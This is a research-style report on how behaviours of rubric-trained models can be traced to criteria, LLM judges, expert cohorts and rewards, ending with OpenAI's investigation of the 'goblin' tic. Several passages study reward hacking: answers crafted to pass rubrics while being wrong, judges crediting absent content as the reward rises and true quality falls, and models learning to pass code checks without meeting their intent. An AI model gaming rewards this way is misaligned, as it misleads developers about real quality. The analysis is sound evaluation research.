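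But the additions also make up a large part of the rubric. In the general-purpose dataset, people wrote an average of 10.4 criteria per prompt, so eight more would be over 40% of the total. The additions are short-lived, because the published algorithm starts with an empty list of them each time it returns to a prompt. Three passes through 1,500 prompts would produce roughly 36,000 additions, compared with 15,528 human-written criteria. Each addition depends on o3-mini, its instructions, and the answers the model happened to produce at that step, so a developer that saved only the original rubrics couldn't reconstruct it.

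*RuACT* (2026) splits criteria that no longer separate good answers from bad ones. When a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts, all of its answers met a given criterion in 35.7% of cases and none did in 25.2%, so about 61% of the time the criterion contributed nothing to the advantages used in training. When every answer meets a criterion, a model proposes narrower child criteria, and the software keeps up to three that some current answers meet and others fail. The children share half of the parent's weight.

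Suppose every answer in the chest-pain group advised urgent care. Criterion A might then get two child criteria, "says how soon to go" and "says not to drive". Of the weight of 2 that the physician gave A, A would keep 1 and each child would get 0.5. The physician had decided how much the advice to seek care should matter, but half of that weight would now reward details that the physician may consider minor. In *RuACT*'s medical training, the parent criteria came from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, so a model had written those too.

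A model can also rewrite an expert's criteria. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained models on HealthBench, starting with its physician-written criteria. Between stages of training, a model proposed clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. The software accepted a revision if it brought verdicts closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review found the requirement unchanged. By the end, 4,727 of 10,448 criteria (45.2%) had changed at least once, either in wording or in a label used to group them. If the reviews worked, the judge still applied the physicians' requirements, but often in a model's words.

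The rubric's final wording isn't enough to explain the trained model either. Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B on the final rubric alone, and its accuracy score on the hard part of HealthBench rose only from 8.83 to 9.04. The full method, with its changing rubric, reached 13.02, and ordinary training with a static judge reached 10.56, so the final rubric apparently did worse than one that never changed. Each figure comes from a single training run, so this ranking could be due to chance. But investigators shouldn't assume that the last version of a rubric is the one that shaped the model, and a lineage record should show when each version was in use.

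Some rubrics have no expert author. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion, a second confirms the defect, and a third repairs the rubric. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that puts Paris in Asia passes, so the third model adds a criterion about geography. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. Each criterion is added because of a bad answer that a model invented, and the developer could at least keep that answer on file.

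*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from 36,591 preference pairs. A model proposes criteria that would distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. The software then learns a weight for each criterion and selects six criteria for each new prompt. The choices behind thousands of pairs influence every weight, so there is no useful answer to the question of who decided that a criterion deserved its weight.

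### How far do model-written criteria depart from experts' criteria?

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared physicians' rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations with rubrics that Qwen3-14B, a small open model, wrote for the same conversations. A judge rated the two sets' similarity at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with a low threshold for counting two criteria as similar, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. Both figures fell to about 41% when the model first saw the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations.

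A reasonable-looking rubric can fail badly. In one conversation, a user in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' 14 criteria include a penalty for recommending maneuvers that a person in labor could never perform on herself. The model's ten criteria are more general, and five of them subtract points for good behavior. For example, a response loses 5 points if it "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care."

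The model's positive points add up to 17 and its negative points to −17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero if a judge applied the criteria literally. An answer could get full marks by meeting the five positive criteria while also recommending home treatment and downplaying the danger. Errors like this may help explain why physician-written answers averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' own. An investigator who read the wording but not the weights would see only sensible safety advice.

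Stronger models write better criteria. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write five draft rubrics per prompt, choose one, add missing criteria and delete misleading ones. They deleted a criterion if a much weaker model's answers met it clearly more often than GPT-5.1's did, so the surviving criteria partly reflect GPT-5.1's habits. They then ranked answers from eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1, by these rubrics and by expert ones. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 across four benchmarks, the highest of the six methods tested.

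A correlation of 1 is unrealistic, because strong models' answers can be close in quality and two experts' rubrics wouldn't produce identical rankings either. But 0.43 is low enough that a model trained on one rubric could learn quite different priorities from a model trained on the other.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improves judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The figure comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which judges chose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. Each judge worked without a rubric, then with one it had written from the prompt, then with a human-written one.

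| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gains from human rubrics range from 22 to 28 percentage points and average about 26. Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, such as ones where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. They also measured the gains for judges choosing between finished answers, not for models trained on the rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models on both kinds of rubric, the model-written ones did about as well as the human ones, but the model that wrote them had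 seen reference answers. The judges in *RubricBench* had only the prompt, so they may have lacked expert knowledge of the particular case more than skill at writing criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also compared model-written criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. One prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which omits the interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, but the model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks. A model trained on such rubrics could learn to invent missing facts, although no criterion calls for this.

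A poor rubric can be worse than none, according to Chen and colleagues. For example, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on another test from 55.6% to 42.9%. But in *RubricBench*, every judge did at least slightly better with its own rubric than without one.

Some evidence also favors model-written rubrics. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators compared rubrics for research questions, and the model-written ones won 40% of their match-ups while the human-written ones won 28%. The annotators were rating coverage and usability, which a long list can offer without setting the right priorities. Sun and colleagues' result is stronger evidence. On *RubricBench*, their criteria reached 82.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics. On the safety pairs, however, their criteria reached 83.8%, compared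 with 92.5% for the human rubrics. Preference data seems to supply much of what models miss when they write criteria from a prompt alone, but less of it for safety, where a missing criterion could do the most damage.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which still takes far less time than writing them. Reviewers can catch a reversed sign or an unreasonable demand, but will find it harder to notice what is missing. Review is also harder with criteria that last for one training step. At a minute each, the 36,000 additions in Rezaei and colleagues' setup would take 600 hours to check, and training would have to stop repeatedly to wait for the reviewers. Reviewing a sample afterwards is more realistic, but it could only reveal a bad pattern, not prevent it.

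### Judges that credit missing content

A judge may not apply a criterion as written, even when an expert wrote every word of it. Fan and Yoon describe a patient with a new stent who wants to know how often to go for checkups, and whether that depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

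To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that the judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer. In one, it deleted everything that could satisfy a particular criterion but kept the generic statements. In the other, a control, it deleted generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges that developers might use for training, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, then scored the original and edited answers. The table shows how often a judge that had credited the criterion in the original still credited it after the edit.

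| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

In the control, which deleted only filler, some verdicts changed even though the required content stayed. GPT-4o-mini withdrew credit only 11 percentage points more often when the required content was deleted than when filler was, and GPT-5.4-mini 25 points more often. So for most criteria, the credit didn't depend on the content that was supposed to earn it. The test assumes GPT-5.5 removed everything relevant, and any traces it left would make the judges look worse than they are. Some answers may also have lacked the content from the start, in which case the original credit was a mistake.

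Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B with each of these judges. The reward rose during training, while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed. This rule would make its scores lower throughout, but it doesn't explain why they fell.

The chest-pain example shows why errors like this matter for tracing. In the earlier ablations, rewording criterion A so that listing the warning signs was enough raised answer 3's advantage from −0.45 to 0.82, the same as answer 1's. A judge that read the original wording that loosely would give the same verdicts and so produce the same advantages. In this kind of training, a criterion's text affects the model only through the verdicts, so a behavior can come from the judge's misreading of a sound criterion.

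Self-distillation, which *RuACT* uses when no answer meets a criterion, is an exception because the model learns partly from its own reading of the criterion. In a test on 100 such cases, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.1% to 91.3%.

Judges also sometimes overlook a stated requirement or add one of their own, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects cases of both. One criterion asked a coding agent to combine similar tests. The judge, GPT-5.4, marked the criterion as met because the agent had combined some of them, even though repetitive tests remained. Zhang and colleagues found that judges misapplied human-written rubrics too. In one case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge picked a winner based on "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention.

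To address this, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion and use the lowest: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Removing these checks, along with a related limit on unsupported claims, lowered the final scores by 1.2 and 2.6 points on two medical tests, again with one training run each. However, the same model gives all three scores, so it may miss the same omission in each.

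Fan and Yoon also use a check that doesn't involve the judge. A small reader model answers multiple-choice questions using only the trained model's response, and they keep only questions that the reader can't answer without that response. This works well for facts, but such questions are harder to write for actions, such as asking where the patient lives.

Before training, Mehta and colleagues' experts check each criterion on edited reference answers, which is similar to the deletion test. When a model writes criteria during training, usually no person checks them this way before the judge applies them.

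### Separating the text from the judge

To find out whether a behavior comes from a criterion's text or from the judge's reading of it, an investigator can change the judge while keeping the text fixed, then do the reverse. The judge here includes its instructions and what it gets to read. HealthBench's judge sees the conversation, while the one in *Rubricon* sees only the answer and one criterion. The *Rubricon* judge therefore can't take into account that a user has clearly pulled a muscle unless the criterion or the answer mentions it.

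An investigator can do much of this without training a model, starting by asking the same judge about saved answers in several ways. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) uses six sets of judging instructions that are meant to be equivalent, and a second author checked each set on 50 examples. If the verdict on an answer changes between sets, it depends on something other than the criterion's text.

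The next step is to run a different judge over the same saved answers and recalculate the covariance between the verdicts on A and the behavior. If the covariance with needless referrals is 0.10 using the training judge and 0.02 using the second judge, most of A's apparent effect depends on the choice of judge. People, ideally including the criterion's author, then need to decide which judge is right, because two models can share a mistake. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the measured harm from rubric training was much smaller when the judge came from the same model family as the training judge.

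Changing the text works the same way. If a paraphrase that physicians consider equivalent changes the training judge's verdicts, the original verdicts depended on an interpretation that the words alone didn't determine. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that judges are often sensitive to such rewording.

Saved answers can't show what the model would have learned under a different judge, so the full test requires retraining. Suppose the physician meant A to cover any prompt medical attention, including a same-day appointment, but the training judge gives credit only for referrals to the emergency room. The investigator rewrites A to say that a same-day appointment counts, picks a second judge, and trains models under all four combinations of wording and judge. The table gives invented rates of needless referral for three possible outcomes.

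| Training conditions | Text is the cause | Judge is the cause | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, training judge | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Original text, second judge | 11% | 4% | 4% |
| Clearer text, training judge | 4% | 11% | 5% |
| Clearer text, second judge | 4% | 4% | 4% |

In the last column, the line was ambiguous and the judge interpreted it badly. Either better wording or a better judge would have fixed the problem. An investigator who tried only one of these changes would blame the physician or the judge, depending on which change they tried. The interaction is 11 − 4 − 5 + 4 = 6 points, compared with zero in the other two columns.

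An interaction combines four averages, so detecting one takes four times as many runs in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size. If identical runs vary by 1 point, detecting an interaction of 2 points requires about eight runs per condition, or 32 in total. At Hong and colleagues' price, those runs would cost $48,000. As with any ablation, testing for an interaction is feasible only for a criterion that recurs in many rubrics or for a whole group of criteria.

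Earlier experiments cover parts of this design. *Judging the Judges* changed only the judge and found a substantial difference. Rewriting criteria one for one brought small and uncertain gains in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. These results are only weak evidence that the judge matters more, because the experiments used different tasks and measures, and the rewriting wasn't aimed at a known ambiguity.

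*RubricBench*, by contrast, suggests that the rubric matters more than the judge. When all seven judges used the human rubrics, six scored within 3 points of each other, and the seventh, GPT-4o-mini, scored at least 9 points below them. Replacing a judge's own rubric with the human one added at least 22 points, though the two rubrics differed in what they required, not just in wording. Developers often use small, cheap judges like GPT-4o-mini for training, so the judge may matter more there than these scores suggest.

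### Criteria written as code

A more radical remedy is to replace the judge with a program, which always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) cite "appropriately recommends urgent care" in *ExecRubrics* as a criterion that is easy for people to read but still needs a judge to interpret it. They had three frontier models translate general criteria, such as accuracy or coherence, into Python functions. A function can handle conditions that a weighted list can't. For example, if the user mentions a penicillin allergy, it can reward alternatives and penalize an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning.

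They tested how often each method preferred the better of two answers on three datasets: HealthBench, ArgQuality (arguments) and HelpSteer (general requests).

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 chooses directly, no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Written criteria, small open judge | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Criteria as code, best version | 53% | 91% | 75% |

The code ran up to 192 times faster than the small judge. But each figure in the last row is for the best of nine versions, picked by its score on that dataset, so it somewhat overstates the code's performance. On HealthBench, even the best version was barely better than chance, although each pair consisted of a physician's answer and one that a model had written to fit rubrics for unrelated questions. Code seems to work for qualities that show in the wording or structure of a text, and much less well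 for medical advice.

Translation also introduces errors. A function that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for medical accuracy declares a maximum score of 20, but its positive parts add up to only 19. Some of Gemini 3.5 Flash's functions appeared to call language-processing tools but did little or nothing with them. The model that translates a criterion also becomes one of its authors, because its translation determines which words or patterns count as meeting the expert's requirement.

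Dhole and colleagues warn that a model trained against such functions could learn to pass the checks without meeting the requirements they stand for. One compromise is to use programs only where a requirement is exact. A program can reliably confirm that an answer has three sections or gives a particular number, but a judge still has to decide whether the advice suits a frightened patient. Fan and Yoon cite *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a method that combines deterministic checks with limits on what the verifier sees.

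The main advantage of code for tracing is that its interpretation of a criterion is written down. A function that searches for the words "emergency room" could teach the chest-pain model the same bad habit as a judge that accepts only that phrase, but an investigator could find the mistake by reading the code.

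## Can a behavior be traced to a group of experts?

An expert cohort is a group of experts who share a specialty, vendor, region or set of instructions. In one respect, a behavior should be easier to trace to a cohort than to a single criterion, because a cohort contributes far more to training. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria. At about 185 criteria each, a tenth of them would have written nearly 5,000. If those physicians all tended to reward advice to seek urgent care, the effect on a model trained on their rubrics could be several percentage points, whereas the effect of a single criterion would usually be too small to detect.

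It is hard to trace a behavior to a group of experts because experts mostly write about their own field. If cardiologists write all the cardiology rubrics and nothing else, their influence on the model can't be separated from the influence of the subject. Statisticians call this confounding, and more data of the same kind doesn't fix it.

### Separating a cohort from its subject

Suppose a developer has equal numbers of prompts about heart symptoms and muscle injuries. Cardiologists write the rubrics for the heart prompts, and family doctors write those for the muscle prompts. The table gives invented figures for the share of rubrics that reward advice to seek urgent care.

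| | Heart prompts | Muscle prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 60% | none written |
| Family doctors | none written | 20% |

The shares differ by 40 points. Cardiologists may be more cautious than family doctors, or heart symptoms may need urgent care more often. The figures fit either explanation, or any mixture of the two, equally well.

Now suppose the developer had picked half of the prompts on each subject at random and given them to the other cohort.

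| | Heart prompts | Muscle prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 60% | 35% |
| Family doctors | 45% | 20% |

This makes it possible to compare the cohorts on the same subject. Cardiologists reward urgent care 15 points more often than family doctors do, on heart and muscle prompts alike. Both cohorts reward it 25 points more often on heart prompts than on muscle prompts. The cohort therefore accounts for 15 points of the original 40-point gap, and the subject accounts for the other 25. The selection has to be random, because cardiologists who chose their own muscle prompts might pick the ones that look most like heart trouble.

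These figures describe only the rubrics. To find out whether the cohort changed the model, the developer would train some models on the cardiologists' rubrics and others on the family doctors', then compare how often each sends people with pulled muscles to the emergency room. Random assignment ensures that both groups of models train on similar prompts. If identical runs vary by 1 point, four runs per cohort would be enough to detect a 2-point difference, at a cost of about $12,000 by Hong and colleagues' estimate.

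Extra runs can't make up for a small number of experts, though. If five cardiologists wrote the rubrics and one was extremely cautious, the experiment could detect a real effect that has nothing to do with cardiology. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, used a partly overlapping design in which five specialists each worked on cases from their own field and on general ones. Comparing the specialists on the general cases would remove much of the effect of subject matter, but with only five people it would compare individuals rather than specialties.

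The closest thing to a retraining experiment used social groups instead of expert cohorts. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then fine-tuned models on the preferences of different groups. The resulting models behaved differently, so a group's preferences can affect a model's behavior, at least when the group rates the answers directly.

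It is easier to look for a group whose opinions a model already shares. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of demographic groups and found that the models matched several groups poorly. But a close match wouldn't show where a model's opinions came from, since a group can share them without having supplied any of the data.

### How much do experts disagree?

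A group of experts can produce a distinctive behavior only if its members judge alike and other experts judge differently. The best data on this come from HealthBench, for which 186 of the 262 physicians judged whether model answers met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed their 60,896 verdicts. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were "met", physicians who answered "met" at random 77% of the time would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. The physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

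These verdicts cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar et al., 2025) describes a subset of 3,671 conversations that have at least one such criterion, meant for checking models against what physicians agree on. The verdicts provide no evidence about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations, some of which contradict each other. Hisada and colleagues found a rubric that awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing, because nobody had reconciled the criteria of several physicians.

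Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variation in the verdicts by source. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the physician for 2.4%, while the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Even the physicians' small share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician marks a criterion as met. If this variation came entirely from a difference between two equally large cohorts, the lenient cohort would mark criteria as met 13 points more often than the strict one. If leniency instead varies from person to person, it mostly averages out, and two random groups of 25 physicians would differ by only a point or two.

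The published data can't show which is true, because they identify physicians only by anonymous codes. Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they judged, which again confounds cohort with subject. Physicians disagreed no more or less when judging within their inferred specialty, but the researchers acknowledge that the test could have missed a real difference. A cohort that was strict about only one kind of case would also be hard to find, because its strictness would mostly be part of the unexplained 81.8%.

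Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty. An apparent difference between cohorts may therefore reflect what each cohort assumed about missing details rather than a difference in medical opinion.

Unclear instructions have a similar effect. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) had three clinicians judge answers to people in a suicidal crisis. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 83.4% of verdicts on average, but on only 75.1% when the criterion was about recognizing the person's distress. The guidelines hadn't specified whether an answer had to name the distress or could just act on it. When the same clinicians rated the safety of each turn in these conversations, their agreement was barely better than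 chance, and Rein and colleagues discarded the ratings.

Regional differences can be large. Hisada and colleagues scored identical answers against machine-translated criteria and against versions adapted for Japan. Verdicts changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% of the unchanged ones, where the only cause was the judge's inconsistency. One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, was about acute chest pain. The translated rubric required a Brazilian emergency number, and none of the 54 answers met that criterion. The adapted version required Japan's number (119), and 48 of the answers met it.

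A model trained on the translated rubric would therefore get no credit for correct advice, because of the health system the physicians had in mind, not because of their temperament. Published guidelines are another shared influence on rubrics. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers test medical AI, examined 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a related test. With the help of a language model, it classified 881 as supported by a guideline and 28 as contradicting one. Two groups of experts that follow different guidelines could write different rubrics even if they agreed on everything else.

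*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a check on 3,000 examples in which GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, matched physicians slightly better than they matched one another, with scores of 0.707 and 0.681 out of 1. A developer that uses such a judge replaces many physicians' judgments with one model's. A cohort's influence must then come mainly from the criteria it wrote and the weights it chose.

### Do experts' priorities reach the model?

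A group of experts has the most influence where its instructions leave it a choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) measured how much choice annotators had in two datasets where people compared answers for safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and one from Anthropic. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" or "reject cruelty". In 15% to 20% of pairs, the principles conflicted, so the annotator had to decide which mattered more. In other pairs, no principle favored either answer.

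When all the applicable principles favored the same answer, annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong because the 21 principles came from a separate project, not from the annotators' instructions, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them.

Conflicts between principles also show which ones annotators and models prioritize. Buyl and colleagues rated the principles the way chess federations rate players, counting a win for a principle when the annotator's choice agreed with it over a rival. They did the same for the choices of reward models and language models, then calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that each model ranked in the opposite order from the annotators. Identical rankings would score 0%, and a random ranking would score about 50% on average.

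| Model | Anthropic data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on the annotators' choices | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model, trained the same way | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B language model, before training with a reward model | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| The same, after training | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B language model, before training with a reward model | 39.1% | 42.3% |
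| The same, after training | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them came no closer to those priorities. If that is typical, an investigator could find a group's priorities in the reward model and wrongly assume that the finished model shares them. The evidence is weak because Buyl and colleagues asked the language models to choose between two answers and didn't examine the models' own writing. On Anthropic's data, Llama-3 chose against the agreed principles about two thirds of the time both before and after training, so it may have been bad at comparing answers.

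### Comparing labelers with experts

Reward models pick up annotators' priorities, so it makes sense to look for biased labels in their training data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small set of trusted comparisons and uses influence functions to estimate whether each training label makes the reward model better or worse at predicting the trusted choices. Labels that make it much worse at this may be biased.

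Min and colleagues tested the method on a known bias by changing 6.56% of 15,000 labels so that the longer answer won. Their trusted set contained comparisons in which the better answer was short. The method gave a randomly chosen biased label a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unbiased one 80% of the time. In a similar test with labels that favored flattery, the figure was 71%. Guessing would achieve 50%, and other statistical methods reached about 60%. The trusted set can be as small as 50 comparisons, but it has to resemble the training data. When they took it from a different dataset, accuracy fell to 62%.

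They also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The method is therefore useful for choosing labels to review. But the reviewers judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct and 15 a tie, so a developer that blamed the labeler every time would be wrong about half the time.

A second experiment compared a simulated expert, Alice, with a simulated non-expert, Bob. Alice labeled 432 pairs of answers and Bob labeled 8,218. Both used the same human ratings of each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she preferred the less wordy of two otherwise equal answers. The software found which of Bob's labels most helped or hurt the prediction of Alice's choices, then used the ratings of those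 answers to calculate better weights for Bob. This raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%, but improved the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%.

Bob's weights work much like those in a four-line rubric, so a similar method might show that a cohort gives too much weight to urgent care. But real experts would also disagree about the ratings themselves, for instance about whether an answer is correct, and the simulation excludes this kind of disagreement.

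These scores could be totaled by cohort, much as Xiao and Aranguri counted source models in OLMo 2, but the comparison would be fair only on prompts assigned to cohorts at random. Otherwise, a cohort that labels the hardest prompts would tend to look the most biased.

### When the vendor's instructions look like expert judgment

Members of a cohort may write similar criteria because someone told them to. For most of the *DistressBench* rubrics, a language model wrote a first draft from a clinician's notes. The model's prompt included a fixed list of seven topics, including a disclaimer that the AI is not a clinician. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the criteria and added 1,731 more. Even so, 669 of the 718 finished rubrics include a criterion about disclaimers.

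A model trained on rubrics like these would probably learn to add disclaimers when someone is in crisis. Rein and colleagues attribute the disclaimer criterion's presence in nearly every rubric to the drafting prompt, but an investigator who saw it so often might conclude that clinicians agree on its importance. The clinicians could have deleted it, so they apparently found it acceptable, though they might never have suggested it themselves.

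Instructions to human authors can have the same effect. Mehta and colleagues describe how experts at Surge AI read several model answers and restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish, but summarizes an economics article in fluent Spanish. The experts write criteria for an advanced learner, because criteria based on the literal request would reward beginner vocabulary. They also put the correct answer into factual criteria, so the judge doesn't have to recall it, and split any criterion too broad to judge reliably.

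These rules are sensible, but they affect what the experts ask for. A physician may care most about tact, which is hard to break into checkable parts, and end up writing mainly about facts and specific actions. If another vendor's instructions led its physicians to write broader criteria, a developer comparing the two groups could mistake a difference in instructions for one in medical judgment. The remedy, as with subjects, is to randomly assign some experts from each group to each set of instructions, then compare the rubrics and the models trained on them.

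### Should developers record who wrote each criterion?

All of these comparisons require some record of authorship. HealthBench's anonymous codes were enough to measure how much individual physicians differ, but not to compare specialties. Hisada and colleagues' published revision logs are more informative. They give each criterion's successive versions, whether the text came from a translation, a model or a physician, and the physicians' reasons for changes, without naming anyone. In these logs, specialists accepted a model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Many of the "Japanese physicians' criteria" are therefore a model's wording that a physician approved.

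The argument against recording more is that experts have good reasons to stay anonymous. Rein and colleagues withhold the identities of their contributors, who wrote about suicide and self-harm. In a small project, removing names may not be enough to keep experts anonymous. The physicians in Hisada and colleagues' project included seven board-certified specialists in four fields, so logging an author's field would narrow the candidates to fewer than two people on average.

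Recording which expert made each judgment also makes it tempting to blame individuals on weak evidence. If a developer tested each of HealthBench's 262 physicians for an unusual influence on the model, at the usual 5% threshold, about 13 would be flagged by chance even if none had one. Experts working as contractors also don't choose the judge, the reward formula or the instructions, which matters both for legal liability and for identifying what caused the behavior. And experts who expect blame may protect themselves by rewarding emergency referrals more often, which would encourage the behavior the developer was trying to explain.

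A reasonable compromise is to give each author a code and record their specialty, region, vendor and the version of the instructions they followed. The vendor would keep the list of names separately, and the developer would publish results only for groups of, say, 20 or more. Outsiders couldn't identify an individual careless or malicious contributor, but the vendor still could. The version of the instructions is the easiest to record because it isn't personal data, and it may explain more than the author's specialty does.

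## What have developers found when they looked for the source of a behavior?

Developers have records that outside researchers rarely see, including the model's training outputs, the score each reward gave them and users' conversations with the finished model. OpenAI used all three to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to one reward, but does not identify a specific criterion or an author. Three other investigations, two by OpenAI and one by Google, did not identify either one.

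### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to count those words too. In ChatGPT's answers, "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

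A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and a second analysis found that the mentions were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The Nerdy prompt described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

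OpenAI then looked at how it had trained the model to adopt personalities. Its coding agent, Codex, compared reinforcement-learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words with and without the prompt over the course of training, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably spread from the personality training to the model's other responses.

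A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many more mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards playful outputs, some of which mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and developers reuse some of its outputs as examples for it to imitate.

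OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did.

As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction became public when OpenAI posted Codex's prompt on GitHub, a few days before the company explained the habit. OpenAI has since published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, which lets users test the instruction's effect but not the effect of the reward.

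### Was the reward really the cause?

Goblin mentions were concentrated in one personality, but this correlation doesn't prove that training caused them. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask about fantasy games more often, and a prompt that asks for playful language could produce goblin mentions without any special training. OpenAI accepts that the prompt was part of the explanation.

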